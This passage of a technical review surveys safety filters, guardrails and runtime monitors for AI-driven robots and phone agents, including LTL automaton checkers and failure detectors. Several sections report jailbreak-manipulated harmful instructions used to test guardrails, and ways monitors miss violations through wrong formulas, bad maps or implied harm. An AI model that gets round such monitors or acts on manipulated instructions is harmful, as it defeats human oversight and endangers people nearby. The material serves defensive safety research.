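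The obvious weakness is that the filter relies on the world model's predictions, even when they are wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data included no cases of it entering a certain danger zone. The world model predicted that on entering the zone, the car would jump to a safe place. The paper's filter, UNISafe, therefore uses several networks trained to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid. The threshold for disagreement comes from recordings of ordinary operation.

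In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, starting from 1,000 random positions. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with a plain latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the plain filter, and the share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%.

Disagreement between the networks is a useful warning only if they make different mistakes. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) sent a simulated car into a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. All the networks kept predicting the old speed, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

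Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error directly. After each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new camera images. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest *V*, and bases its decision on that value. The idea is the same as checking every state consistent with the sensor readings, except that the range of states depends on the world model's recent errors.

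The radius starts at a percentile of past errors and adapts during operation. The percentile rises by four points after a prediction misses by more than the radius and drops by one point after each prediction that falls inside it. These adjustments balance when about one prediction in five falls outside the radius. A ceiling on the radius keeps the search from going too far into latent states that don't correspond to anything physical.

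The team tried this on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. In familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures. When the recorded movement jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still worked well, but the other two mostly did not. When the images were ten steps (about 0.67 seconds) old, the best of the older filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one. The new filter took an average of 39.59 milliseconds per step, about twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

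A tomato on the floor is closer to a task failure than to a safety violation, and replayed recordings cannot show how a live policy would react to being overridden. The method also has no formal safety guarantee, partly because a fifth of its predictions are expected to fall outside the radius. Even so, the result with old images is encouraging, because stale data often look normal. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead trains the safety policy against a network that pushes the world model's predictions towards bad but plausible outcomes.

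Learned filters can also reject too many safe actions. If the world model represents a ball with a clear path and a ball with a block in its way with nearly the same latent state, a filter that uses this state can hardly distinguish them. Mootz and colleagues measure the problem by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If 30 of 100 safe actions fall into cells that also contain an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least those 30 to catch every unsafe action. Training the filter better does not help if the world model has already discarded the difference. In a visual navigation task, the best design gave the filter its own image encoder, trained only on safety labels. This filter rejected fewer safe actions than one attached to the planner's world model, whether or not that model had also been trained with safety labels.

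### Should safety be separate or built in?

All these filters correct the policy's output without changing the policy itself. Other researchers train the policy to behave safely, and the two groups disagree about how much this training can achieve.

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues argue that embodied agents need guardrails separate from the model that controls them. If safety exists only inside the model, nothing can stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. Training data rarely include catastrophic failures, so the model has had the least practice with the most serious mistakes. Safety requirements also change, and engineers can update or audit a separate module without retraining the model. Kim and colleagues therefore want every command to pass through a guardrail that the model cannot bypass and that shares no parameters or training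 objective with it.

The paper also acknowledges that a crude guardrail can create danger, for instance by freezing a robot with a hot pan in its hand when a child walks in. In the proposed design, the monitor instead converts the danger into a keep-out distance that the safety filter can enforce, such as 1.0 metre for a hot pan rather than 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision risk. The robot then slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther from the child. This example is only an illustration, as the paper reports no experiments.

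The best-known work on training for safety is *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour, then trained a VLA to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping the expected cost of violations below a set limit. Li and colleagues point out that this makes safety part of the training objective rather than a filter added at deployment. Paper Notes' summary reports that the cost of violations fell by 83.58% and task performance rose by 3.85%.

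A budget on expected cost limits only the average, so a policy can meet it and still have an occasional terrible run. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) aims to reduce this problem by changing what the policy learns from each situation. During training, a network estimates whether the robot can still stay safe. If so, the policy learns only to do the task better, and if not, it learns only to get back to safety. Despite its name, ShieldVLA runs no shield during operation. In five simulated environments, the cost of violations was between 21% and 74% lower than with SafeVLA's method. The share of runs that reached the goal without any violation averaged 50%, up from 37%.

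Tayal and Nambi also tested a barrier-function filter. It had a lower violation cost than SafeVLA in all five environments, but fewer safe successes in four of them. *SafeDojo* (2026) found a similar trade-off on the obstacle tasks designed by Hu and colleagues. Its method trains a VLA inside a video world model, where collisions cause no physical damage, and raises the penalty for predicted contact whenever the average predicted contact exceeds a set limit. All the policies in the comparison started from the same VLA, which had learned from collision-free demonstrations. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

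| Method, with obstacles near the target | Tasks completed | Completed without collision | Completed tasks that included a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% |
| Demonstrations plus the AEGIS filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 12% |
| SafeVLA's constrained training | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% |
| SafeDojo's training in a world model | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% |

The trained policies completed far more tasks safely, but when the filtered robot completed a task, it was the least likely to have hit something. These averages don't show how many of the unfinished runs involved collisions, so we can't tell from them which robot was safest overall. The ranking depends on whether an unfinished task counts as a bad outcome, which it does for a warehouse operator but perhaps not for someone standing next to the arm.

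AEGIS raised task success in its developers' tests but lowered it here. The two studies used different VLAs, and some policies may cope with correction better than others. Hu and colleagues noticed that their filter sometimes pushed the arm higher than it had usually been in the training data, after which the policy behaved erratically. Cao and Bansal likewise had more unfinished runs in simulation when the world model was unreliable, because their policy had never learned to resume a task after an intervention. A policy trained to avoid obstacles does not have this problem, nor does it need the precise geometry and camera calibration that, according to *SafeDojo*, make barrier functions impractical in open-ended settings.

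Supporters of guardrails mainly reply that a trained policy may fail in conditions it did not encounter in training. Tayal and Nambi tested this by changing colours and lighting together. In one navigation environment, the violation cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7 for their policy and from 14.6 to 22.7 for SafeVLA's. In another, the violation cost for their policy fell. Trained-in safety evidently survives some changes, but a new colour is a milder test than a new kind of hazard, and all the tests took place in simulation.

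Separate guardrails have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues concede that a guardrail built on similar models and data may make the same mistakes as the policy. The car in the slippery zone is a small example. The networks meant to expose the world model's errors were trained on the same recordings and had the same blind spot. A protective stop with its own scanner is far more independent, but it can interpret much less of the scene.

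The case for combining training with a filter seems strong, because training reduces how often a robot proposes something dangerous and a filter can catch some of the dangerous proposals that remain. Kim and colleagues present guardrails as a complement to training and suggest that policies should learn to avoid actions that a guardrail would reject. Neither of the two comparisons tested a filter on a policy that had gone through constrained training, so it isn't known how much of the lost task success this combination would recover.

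## Can written safety rules be checked before each step?

A monitor has to apply a rule such as "never enter the room while a person is on the floor" before the robot turns its plan, a list of named steps such as "go to the hallway", into motor commands. Whether a movement breaks this rule depends on where the robot is going and who is in the room. A filter on motor commands can slow an arm near someone's hand, but it can't apply this kind of rule.

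### How an automaton checks a plan

Engineers often write these rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what must happen, and in what order. It adds operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. With "!" for "not", the rule becomes

G(*person on floor* → !*enter room*).

Software can turn such a formula into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states. This rule needs only two states, "no violation" and "violation". At each step, the automaton takes as input whether each statement is true. If both are true, it moves to "violation" and stays there.

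| Next step | Person on the floor, according to the map | Robot enters the room | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the hallway | No | No | No violation |
| Look through the door | Yes | No | No violation |
| Enter the room | Yes | Yes | Violation |

The monitor blocks the third step before the robot takes it. A single check at the start would have passed the whole plan, because the map did not yet show the person.

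Some rules require the automaton to track what has already happened. "Don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge" needs three states: fish still out, fish put away, and violation. Picking up the pie is a violation only while the fish is still out. The rule "close the fridge if you have opened it" allows the fridge to be open during the plan but not at the end, so the monitor must also check the final state.

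Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built a monitor of this kind for robots that plan with a language model. A person writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into linear temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. When the monitor blocks a step, a language model explains the violation and the planner tries again. In one example, a robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. The monitor blocked picking up the book until the robot had turned on the coffee machine. It also kept the robot from finishing until the robot had visited the television and put the mail on the office table.

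The team tested the monitor on 20 simulated household tasks, with one to five rules at a time. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot visited rooms, and the other also covered handling objects.

| Planner | Room rules: safe runs | Room rules: tasks completed | Object rules: safe runs | Object rules: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
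| Rules in its prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Automaton, unchecked translation | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Automaton, expert-checked translation | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The perfect scores in the last row are unsurprising. The simulator gave the monitor the exact location of everything, so with correct formulas it could hardly miss a violation. The row above it is more informative because it shows that when rules were mistranslated, the wrong formulas let some violations through and also blocked steps that the robot needed to take.

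Yang and colleagues gave a four-legged Spot robot two tasks with up to ten rules. All runs with the automaton were safe. When the rules were only in the planner's prompt, 34% of runs were safe, and none were safe with more than five rules. The researchers assumed correct translations and no mechanical failures.

### Rules written for the scene

An expert can't check new formulas every time a robot enters an unfamiliar room. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) therefore uses a second language model to write them. Its system, RoboGuard, starts from a few general rules and a list of the actions the robot can perform. In the main experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, harm no one and avoid hazardous areas.

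As the robot moves, its mapping software keeps a graph of regions and objects, with links showing which regions connect and where the robot can reach each object. The second language model receives the general rules, the list of actions and this graph, but not the user's instruction, so a misleading instruction cannot influence it directly. It reasons through each rule in turn and writes formulas for the scene. For example, if the graph contains a construction area, "avoid hazardous areas" might become G(!*go to construction area*).

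RoboGuard then joins all the formulas with "and", converts them into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the plan satisfies the formulas and the robot receives it unchanged. Otherwise RoboGuard discards the plan and returns the safety formulas as the specification to follow. If these are all prohibitions, a robot can satisfy them by standing still, which is not always safe.

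Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this second stage always produces a plan that satisfies the generated formulas, whatever the planner proposed. They do not prove that the formulas are correct or complete. If the language model fails to write a rule about the construction area, a plan to drive through it passes the check.

*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for robots that work alongside people. The monitor is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It assesses the risk, works out which actions the safety policy permits and selects the least restrictive one. Proofs about this code can rule out mistakes in the monitor's logic, but not errors in the description of the scene it receives.

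Simulation tests of RoboGuard used 70 harmful instructions in each of three types of environment, covering seven kinds of behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit. The planner refused nearly all of them when they were stated plainly, so the main test used versions manipulated to get past its refusals. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92.3% to 2.3%. The share rose to 5.2% when the manipulation drew on full knowledge of the guardrail's internals. Harmless tasks, such as finding a place to sit, all succeeded with or without the guardrail.

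Since the second stage enforces whatever formulas it receives, the remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas. Some rules were too complex, and others depended on subtleties, such as that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In a set of office environments, the failure rate was 4.3% with step-by-step reasoning, 12.8% without it, and 25.7% when the team also made the model's output more random.

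The team also ran RoboGuard on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. Without the guardrail, the robot carried out all 35 manipulated instructions. With it, the robot carried out none of them and still completed all ten harmless tasks. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because zero failures in 35 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, and the trials covered only seven kinds of behaviour. The rules also changed as the robot explored. In one run, the map was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no restrictions. When the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a rule that stopped the robot from driving into them.

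Each check takes one query to the language model and about 4,300 tokens (words or word fragments). Ravichandran and colleagues consider this efficient enough to run while the robot works, but a token count does not measure how long the robot has to wait.

### Looking back and looking ahead

RoboGuard's formulas mostly concern where the robot goes and what it inspects. A household robot also needs rules that depend on the condition of objects. For example, turning on a microwave is dangerous if there is a fork inside. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail in which a VLM writes such rules as short pieces of code, called executable predicates, that return true if they detect a danger. The VLM bases them on the instruction, the current camera image and the proposed action.

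For the look ahead, the VLM lists the visible objects along with properties such as "sharp" or "switched on". It then retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory of earlier situations, which starts with eight examples. Each case gets the score

*w* × (0.6 × *similarity of the action* + 0.4 × *similarity of the context*),

where *w* gives the rarer kind of case more weight, so that the many harmless cases don't crowd out the dangerous ones. Guided by these cases, the VLM reasons about the proposed action and writes predicates for it, for instance one that checks whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer. A Python interpreter runs them, and if any returns true, the guardrail blocks the action.

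The look back uses a record of recent actions and three kinds of predicate. A prerequisite requires one action to come before another, such as removing the fork before starting the microwave. An obligation requires a follow-up within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. An adjacency predicate requires the follow-up to come immediately. If the robot breaks one of these, the guardrail inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan. One weakness is that the limit counts steps instead of seconds. Two steps might take ten seconds or several minutes, and how hot a pan gets depends on how long the stove has been on.

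New cases enter the memory if their code runs without errors. That code can still express a bad rule, so a mistake stored in the memory may affect later decisions.

The developers tested RoboSafe on SafeAgentBench, a set of safe and unsafe household instructions for agents in a simulated home. The comparison systems included GuardAgent, a framework made for software agents, such as those that handle health-care queries. GuardAgent received eight examples from SafeAgentBench, the same number as RoboSafe. The comparison also included ThinkSafe, in which a model judges each action, and AgentSpec, which applies hand-written rules. The figures are averages over three agents.

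| Guardrail | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed | Long tasks planned safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| GuardAgent | 54.2% | 53.9% | 8.7% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

GuardAgent let through more than half of the unsafe tasks and blocked many of the safe ones, which suggests that a framework for software agents needs more than a few household examples to work on a robot. The long tasks carried dangers that depend on the order of actions, such as leaving a stove on. RoboSafe did much better than the others on these tasks, but the agent still failed to produce a safe plan in nearly two thirds of cases. The developers also tried RoboSafe on a small real robot arm, where it stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden cube on someone lying below, but two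 cases are too few to show how reliably it works.

### A less flattering comparison

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got very different results in an independent test, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They ran six guardrails on the same agents and 300 safe tasks from SafeAgentBench. RoboSafe stopped 91% of the safe tasks, and the agent completed only 11.3% of the 300, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail. With a different language model as planner, RoboSafe still stopped 75%.

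RoboSafe was also the best of the six at preventing harm. It reduced the share of manipulated harmful instructions that ended in harm from 47.7% to 5.8%, although a guardrail that stops nearly everything would also prevent most harm.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the developers' own test, in which the agent completed 89% of safe tasks. The two tests used different agents. Wang and colleagues also classify RoboSafe as a text-only guardrail that checks actions against the simulator's state, whereas its developers describe it as working from camera images. Wang and colleagues blame the false alarms on oversensitive predicates written by the language model. It seems unwise to rely on the 89% figure until someone else reproduces it.

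RoboGuard rarely interrupted safe tasks. Wang and colleagues give its false-alarm rate for only one planner, where it was 3.3%. But on harmful instructions with the other planner, it intervened in only about 18% of runs, and 23.9% of runs ended in harm. Its developers had tested it on a wheeled robot that moves around and inspects things. Household tasks involve many more actions and objects, so its rules may have transferred badly.

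The processing times also differed from what the developers had reported. Per task, RoboSafe's own processing took 22.8 seconds, RoboGuard's took 7.6 seconds, and AgentSpec's took almost no time because it matches actions against fixed rules without calling a model. *RoboSafe* reports 0.15 seconds for verification and action together. That leaves hardly any time for a VLM to write the predicates, so the figure probably covers only running the finished code.

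A robot can perhaps spend several seconds on a safety check before it starts a task, but not before every movement. According to the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), checks that run as often as the motor commands must need little computation and be fixed before execution, while a slower model can make the judgments that can wait. An automaton suits the frequent checks because it takes almost no time to run once the rules have been translated into formulas.

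### Monitors for agents that operate screens

Agents that use a phone or computer through its screen are easier to check, because the device already stores most of the facts that a rule needs. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, built a monitor called VeriSafe Agent for phones. If a user asks for a table at a certain restaurant before 7 p.m., a language model translates the request into a rule like this:

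*right restaurant* and *today* and *time before 19:00* and *table available* → *reserve*.

Here the arrow means that the agent may reserve only once all the conditions hold. Before the agent's tap takes effect, code inside the app intercepts it and reports what it would change. The monitor compares this change with the rule. If an intermediate step looks wrong, the monitor warns the agent but lets it continue. If a final step, such as the reservation, doesn't satisfy every condition, the monitor blocks it and lists what is missing.

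Lee and colleagues tested the monitor on 300 instructions across 18 apps. In half of the cases, the recorded actions did not match the instruction. The best version, which was given a stored list of suitable conditions for each instruction, detected 99.3% of the mismatches and had a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. On the harder instructions, a language model that reviewed each action before execution had a false-alarm rate of 60%. Feedback from the monitor also helped the agent complete more tasks. Of 25 hard tasks, the agent completed 10 by itself, 19 with the monitor, and 23 with the monitor and its stored lists.

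Several parts of this method would work on a robot. The language model translates the instruction into a rule only once, so later checks are fast and the total computation hardly grows with the length of the task. A second model translates the rule back into English, and a third compares the result with the original request, which can expose a mistranslation without an expert. Stricter checks before irreversible steps make even more sense for a robot. In VeriSafe Agent, though, the agent marks which steps are critical. A fixed list would be better for a robot's guardrail, since an agent that misunderstands its task may also misjudge which steps are critical.

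The monitor relies on precise information from the app, which an embodied agent in a kitchen would not have. App developers write five to ten lines of code for each kind of state the monitor needs, and the app then reports that state. (For the test, the researchers labelled the screens by hand.) The monitor can check "time before 19:00" against a stored value, but in a kitchen it would have to infer "the pan is empty" from an image.

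Checking single steps is also a poor way to predict how safe the whole task will be. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails on computer tasks in which a harmless request could lead an agent to do something like overwrite the wrong file. The best guardrail classified 79.9% of individual actions correctly. In 45 complete tasks, however, it reduced the number that the agent completed unsafely from 17 to 15 (37.8% to 33.3%), and the number completed safely stayed the same.

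*OS-Sentinel* (2025) combines rules with a model's judgement to check phone agents, because rules miss dangers that depend on context and a model may miss explicit changes to the system.

### When the check works and the plan is still dangerous

A formula can be valid LTL and mean something slightly different from the English rule. One figure in the paper by Yang and colleagues translates the rule about the pie and the fish as

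!*pie picked up* U *fish in fridge*.

In standard LTL, U also requires its second part to come true eventually. A robot that leaves both the pie and the fish alone would therefore break the formula, though it obeys the English sentence. A weaker form of "until", which Yang and colleagues use in a longer example, avoids this. Using the standard form here is an easy mistake to overlook, and other mistakes could allow an action that the rule was meant to forbid.

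*LabGuard* (2026), which covers laboratory robots, allows fewer such errors by restricting the form a translation can take. A model converts each written laboratory rule into a form with fixed fields, and a compiler matches it to a library of checks. For instance, a rule about incompatible chemicals activates a check on materials. The compiler confirms that a suitable check exists before producing a monitor, so engineers can see which rules have none. However, the model could still select the wrong check.

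A correct formula gives the wrong answer if the map is wrong. Suppose the person on the floor is behind a sofa and the map doesn't show them. Then *person on floor* evaluates to false, and the automaton lets the robot in. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that a badly compromised one would cause safety failures.

VeriSafe Agent handles missing information more cautiously. Until the app has shown a value, any condition on that value counts as false, so the agent cannot reserve a table before the app confirms that one is available. A robot's rule could work in the same way:

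G(*enter room* → *whole floor seen and clear*).

The robot would then have to look behind the sofa before going in. This would slow it down, and in a cluttered room it might never get permission to enter. It would still depend on its cameras to recognise a person in view.

Dangers that no rule mentions are the hardest to prevent. General rules such as "do not harm anyone" cover them only if the language model detects that a particular object or action could cause harm. Ordinary text filters are a poor backup. Karne and Balaji (2026) found in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* that text guards built for chat miss most robot instructions whose harm is only implied, although people recognise most of them. In the GRASP Lab article, Robey, Ravichandran and their co-authors recommend combining explicit rules with safety checks at several stages of the system and safety information in the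 training data.

Even a complete set of rules can only refer to the steps that the planner names, and the name of a step doesn't determine how the robot will move. Ravichandran and colleagues note that LTL may be unsuitable when safety depends on the physics of a movement. The policy may also fail to carry out the approved step. A robot tested by Wu and colleagues was supposed to pick up the soup but took the cream cheese instead. A rule checker that only reads the plan would not have detected this mistake.

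## Can a robot's own policy reveal that it is failing?

A robot's policy computes thousands of numbers before the arm moves. When the robot is about to drop a mug or pick up the wrong jar, some of these numbers may differ from those in a successful run. A monitor that reads them needs no written rules or map of the room. It can look for internal features unlike those in the training data, action chunks that are inconsistent with each other, or activation patterns that preceded earlier failures. Researchers have tested these detectors almost entirely on task failures, many of which harm nobody.

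Much current work builds on or competes with two earlier systems, Sentinel (2024) and SAFE (2025). Sentinel tests whether successive action chunks agree and uses a VLM to check whether the task is progressing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) assigns the first check to erratic movement and the second to a robot that makes no progress on its task. Neither check needs examples of failure. SAFE does, because it trains one small classifier on a policy's activations in successful and failed runs of many tasks.

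### Features unlike the training data

In many VLAs, the last layer is a simple linear one that turns lists of numbers, called features, into motor commands, with one list for each command in the chunk. Scenes like those in training tend to produce features in the same region, so a detector can measure how far the current ones lie outside it. Ordinary distance is a poor measure because some features vary a lot in normal operation and others hardly at all. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

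*D*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*).

Here *f* is the current list of features, *μ* is the average list over the training data, and the covariance matrix *Σ* records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 in the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to *D*², while the same deviation in the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16.

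*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) adapted this distance to VLAs that generate actions by flow matching. Such a policy starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form an action chunk, so its features vary between computations even if the scene stays the same. The detector removes this variation by using the same random numbers every time and reading the features at the first step. This seems to matter a great deal. When the team gave a related detector features with the usual randomness, its score on one policy fell from 0.73 to 0.49 (1 is perfect).

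The detector also keeps a separate average and covariance matrix for each position in the chunk and takes the largest resulting distance as its score. Commands further in the future are harder to predict, which may be why their features look different.

Other detectors learn what familiar observations look like. FIPER, the system introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), uses random network distillation. It trains one network to imitate the outputs of another, which has frozen random weights, on observations from successful runs. The imitation is worse on unfamiliar observations, so the gap between the two outputs serves as a score for unfamiliarity. Another method, logpZO, trains a flow model that maps familiar observations back to ordinary random noise. Unfamiliar observations map to unusually large values.

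### When action chunks disagree

A robot usually switches to a new chunk before finishing the old one, so the unused end of the old chunk and the beginning of the new one cover the same moments. In a successful run, these two parts mostly agree. In this made-up example, each chunk contains six positions of the hand along one axis, in centimetres, and the robot executes three of them.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
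|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chunk | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | | | | | | |
| Second chunk | | | | 16 | 18 | 21 | 23 | 25 | 27 | | | |
| Third chunk | | | | | | | 20 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 |

The first two chunks overlap at steps 4 to 6, where they differ by 0, 0 and 1 centimetres, or 0.33 on average. The second and third overlap at steps 7 to 9, where they differ by 3, 8 and 12 centimetres, or 7.67 on average. The second chunk would have kept the hand moving in the same direction, but the third moves it back.

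A mismatch of one centimetre matters more while the hand is threading a needle than while it is crossing a table. Seligmann and colleagues therefore divide the average difference by *v*, the distance between the lowest and highest positions in the new chunk's part of the overlap:

*c* = (average of |*old* − *new*|) / *v*.

In the example, *v* is 5 centimetres both times, so *c* rises from 0.07 to 1.53. On a real arm, the detector averages this value over three axes and sets a minimum for *v*, because a hand that is nearly still would otherwise produce very large scores.

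One change of plan is not a failure, so the detector smooths the score over time:

*s*(new) = 0.9 × *s*(old) + 0.1 × *c*.

If *s* starts at 0.07 and each new chunk disagrees with the last by 1.53, *s* climbs to 0.22, 0.35, 0.47 and 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm sounds at the fourth disagreement, which comes 1.5 seconds after the first if the robot gets a new chunk every half-second.

Sentinel's own consistency test, STAC, requires more computation. It samples many possible chunks each time, and compares the old set with the new set where they overlap. FIPER also samples many chunks, but measures how scattered they are at a single moment. Variance would be misleading here. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, its samples will lie far apart even though each is a sound plan. FIPER instead divides space into cells and computes the entropy,

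*E* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of samples in cell *i*. If half the samples go left and half go right, the entropy is 1 bit. If they spread evenly over eight cells, it is 3 bits. Adding up the entropies for all the steps in the chunk gives the action score.

### Should an alarm require both signs or either?

FIPER scores how unfamiliar the observations are and how uncertain the actions are, sums each score over a short window, and raises an alarm only if both sums are high. An unfamiliar scene may be harmless if the policy still produces clear actions, and a successful run can include brief uncertainty.

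Römer and colleagues tested this rule on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (an arm folding a rope into a pretzel shape and a mobile robot pushing a chair into place). To provoke failures, the tests included changes such as different block sizes or a rotated rope. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO and 0.68 for STAC. It ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair. The researchers chose each method's window length and type of threshold based on its results on these same tasks, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

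They also tried raising the alarm when either sign appeared.

| Signs required | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Varies during the run | 91% | 35% |
| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either | Varies during the run | 100% | 95% |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% |

Requiring both signs clearly helps, but in the best overall configuration, more than a third of successful runs still triggered an alarm. The paper suggests the "either" rule for settings where a failure could injure someone. That makes sense only if a false alarm causes little disruption and people will still respond after dozens of false alarms.

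VLA-FAIL uses the "either" rule to combine the feature distance with the consistency score. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per task for each of two VLAs, π0.5 (a predecessor of the fridge-opening π0.7) and the smaller X-VLA. The consistency score worked well when the robot made fast, jerky movements. The feature distance worked well when the robot repeated one movement endlessly or fell back on a default movement that didn't fit the scene.

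The paper ranks detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, and recall is the detection rate. A perfect detector scores 1, while random scoring gets roughly the share of runs that fail, so the two columns below are not comparable. Each figure is an average over the six tasks.

| Detector | Chunks sampled each time | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
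| Entropy of sampled actions | 32 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Training error on the policy's own actions | 32 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| STAC | 32 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Consistency score alone | 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Feature distance alone | 1 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| VLA-FAIL | 1 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The team concludes that only the combination is reliable across tasks. These averages don't really support that, since the consistency score alone does slightly better with X-VLA and clearly better with π0.5. The feature distance mainly makes detection faster, because it needs no smoothing and on several tasks gives earlier warnings with similar accuracy. The low-compute detectors are competitive with methods that sample 32 chunks, and the combined detector adds only one to three milliseconds to each computation.

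### Learning from failed runs

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In its simplest form, it computes

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds a learned weight for each one, *b* is a constant, and *σ* squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until failed runs score high and successful runs score low.

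Failed runs are hard to learn from because they consist largely of correct behaviour. A robot may grasp a carrot properly, carry it across the table and then drop it beside the bowl. According to *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), SAFE labels every step of such a run as a failure, so its classifier learns to associate a good grasp with failing. Having people mark when each run went wrong would avoid this, but it takes a lot of work.

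Park and colleagues need only the outcome of each run. Their detector reads the activations in order and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The first part of its training compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one:

*loss* = max(0, 1 − *highest failed* + *highest successful*).

Suppose the steps of a failed run score 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and the highest score in a successful run is 0.4. The loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.6, and training reduces it by widening the gap between the two runs' highest scores. The loss does not require the good grasp at the start of the failed run to score high.

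The second part treats the sharpest rise in the score, here from 0.2 to 0.8, as the start of the failure. It requires the average score from then on to exceed the earlier average by a set margin, such as 0.5. Here the average is 0.15 before the rise and 0.75 from then on, so the run already meets this condition. The full method raised balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points compared with giving every step the run's label.

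The team held back some tasks from training to see whether the detector would work on them. The tests used three VLAs, two sets of simulated household tasks (LIBERO-10 and VLABench) and a real UFactory xArm 6. The table shows balanced accuracy on the held-back tasks, using the better of SAFE's two versions.

| Setting | Policy | Feature distance | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
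| LIBERO-10 | π0 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| VLABench | π0.5 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Real arm, cubes | π0.5 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Real arm, kitchen | π0.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, feature distance scored 0.67 on familiar tasks but close to chance on new ones, which is unsurprising because everything about a new task looks somewhat unfamiliar. This version was also simpler than the one in VLA-FAIL, because for π0 and π0.5 it used the features from the last step of generating an action instead of fixing the random numbers. On VLABench, a detector that compares activations with their nearest neighbours in the training runs scored 0.70 on new tasks, almost as high as Hide-and-Seek.

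In a test by Qiao and colleagues, a detector that reads activations did no better than chance on new tasks. The results on the real arm are better than that test would suggest, perhaps partly because the new tasks in the Hide-and-Seek tests came from the same sets as the training tasks. The scores also average three settings with target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, which would be high for a robot that works all day.

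### Detectors whose features have names

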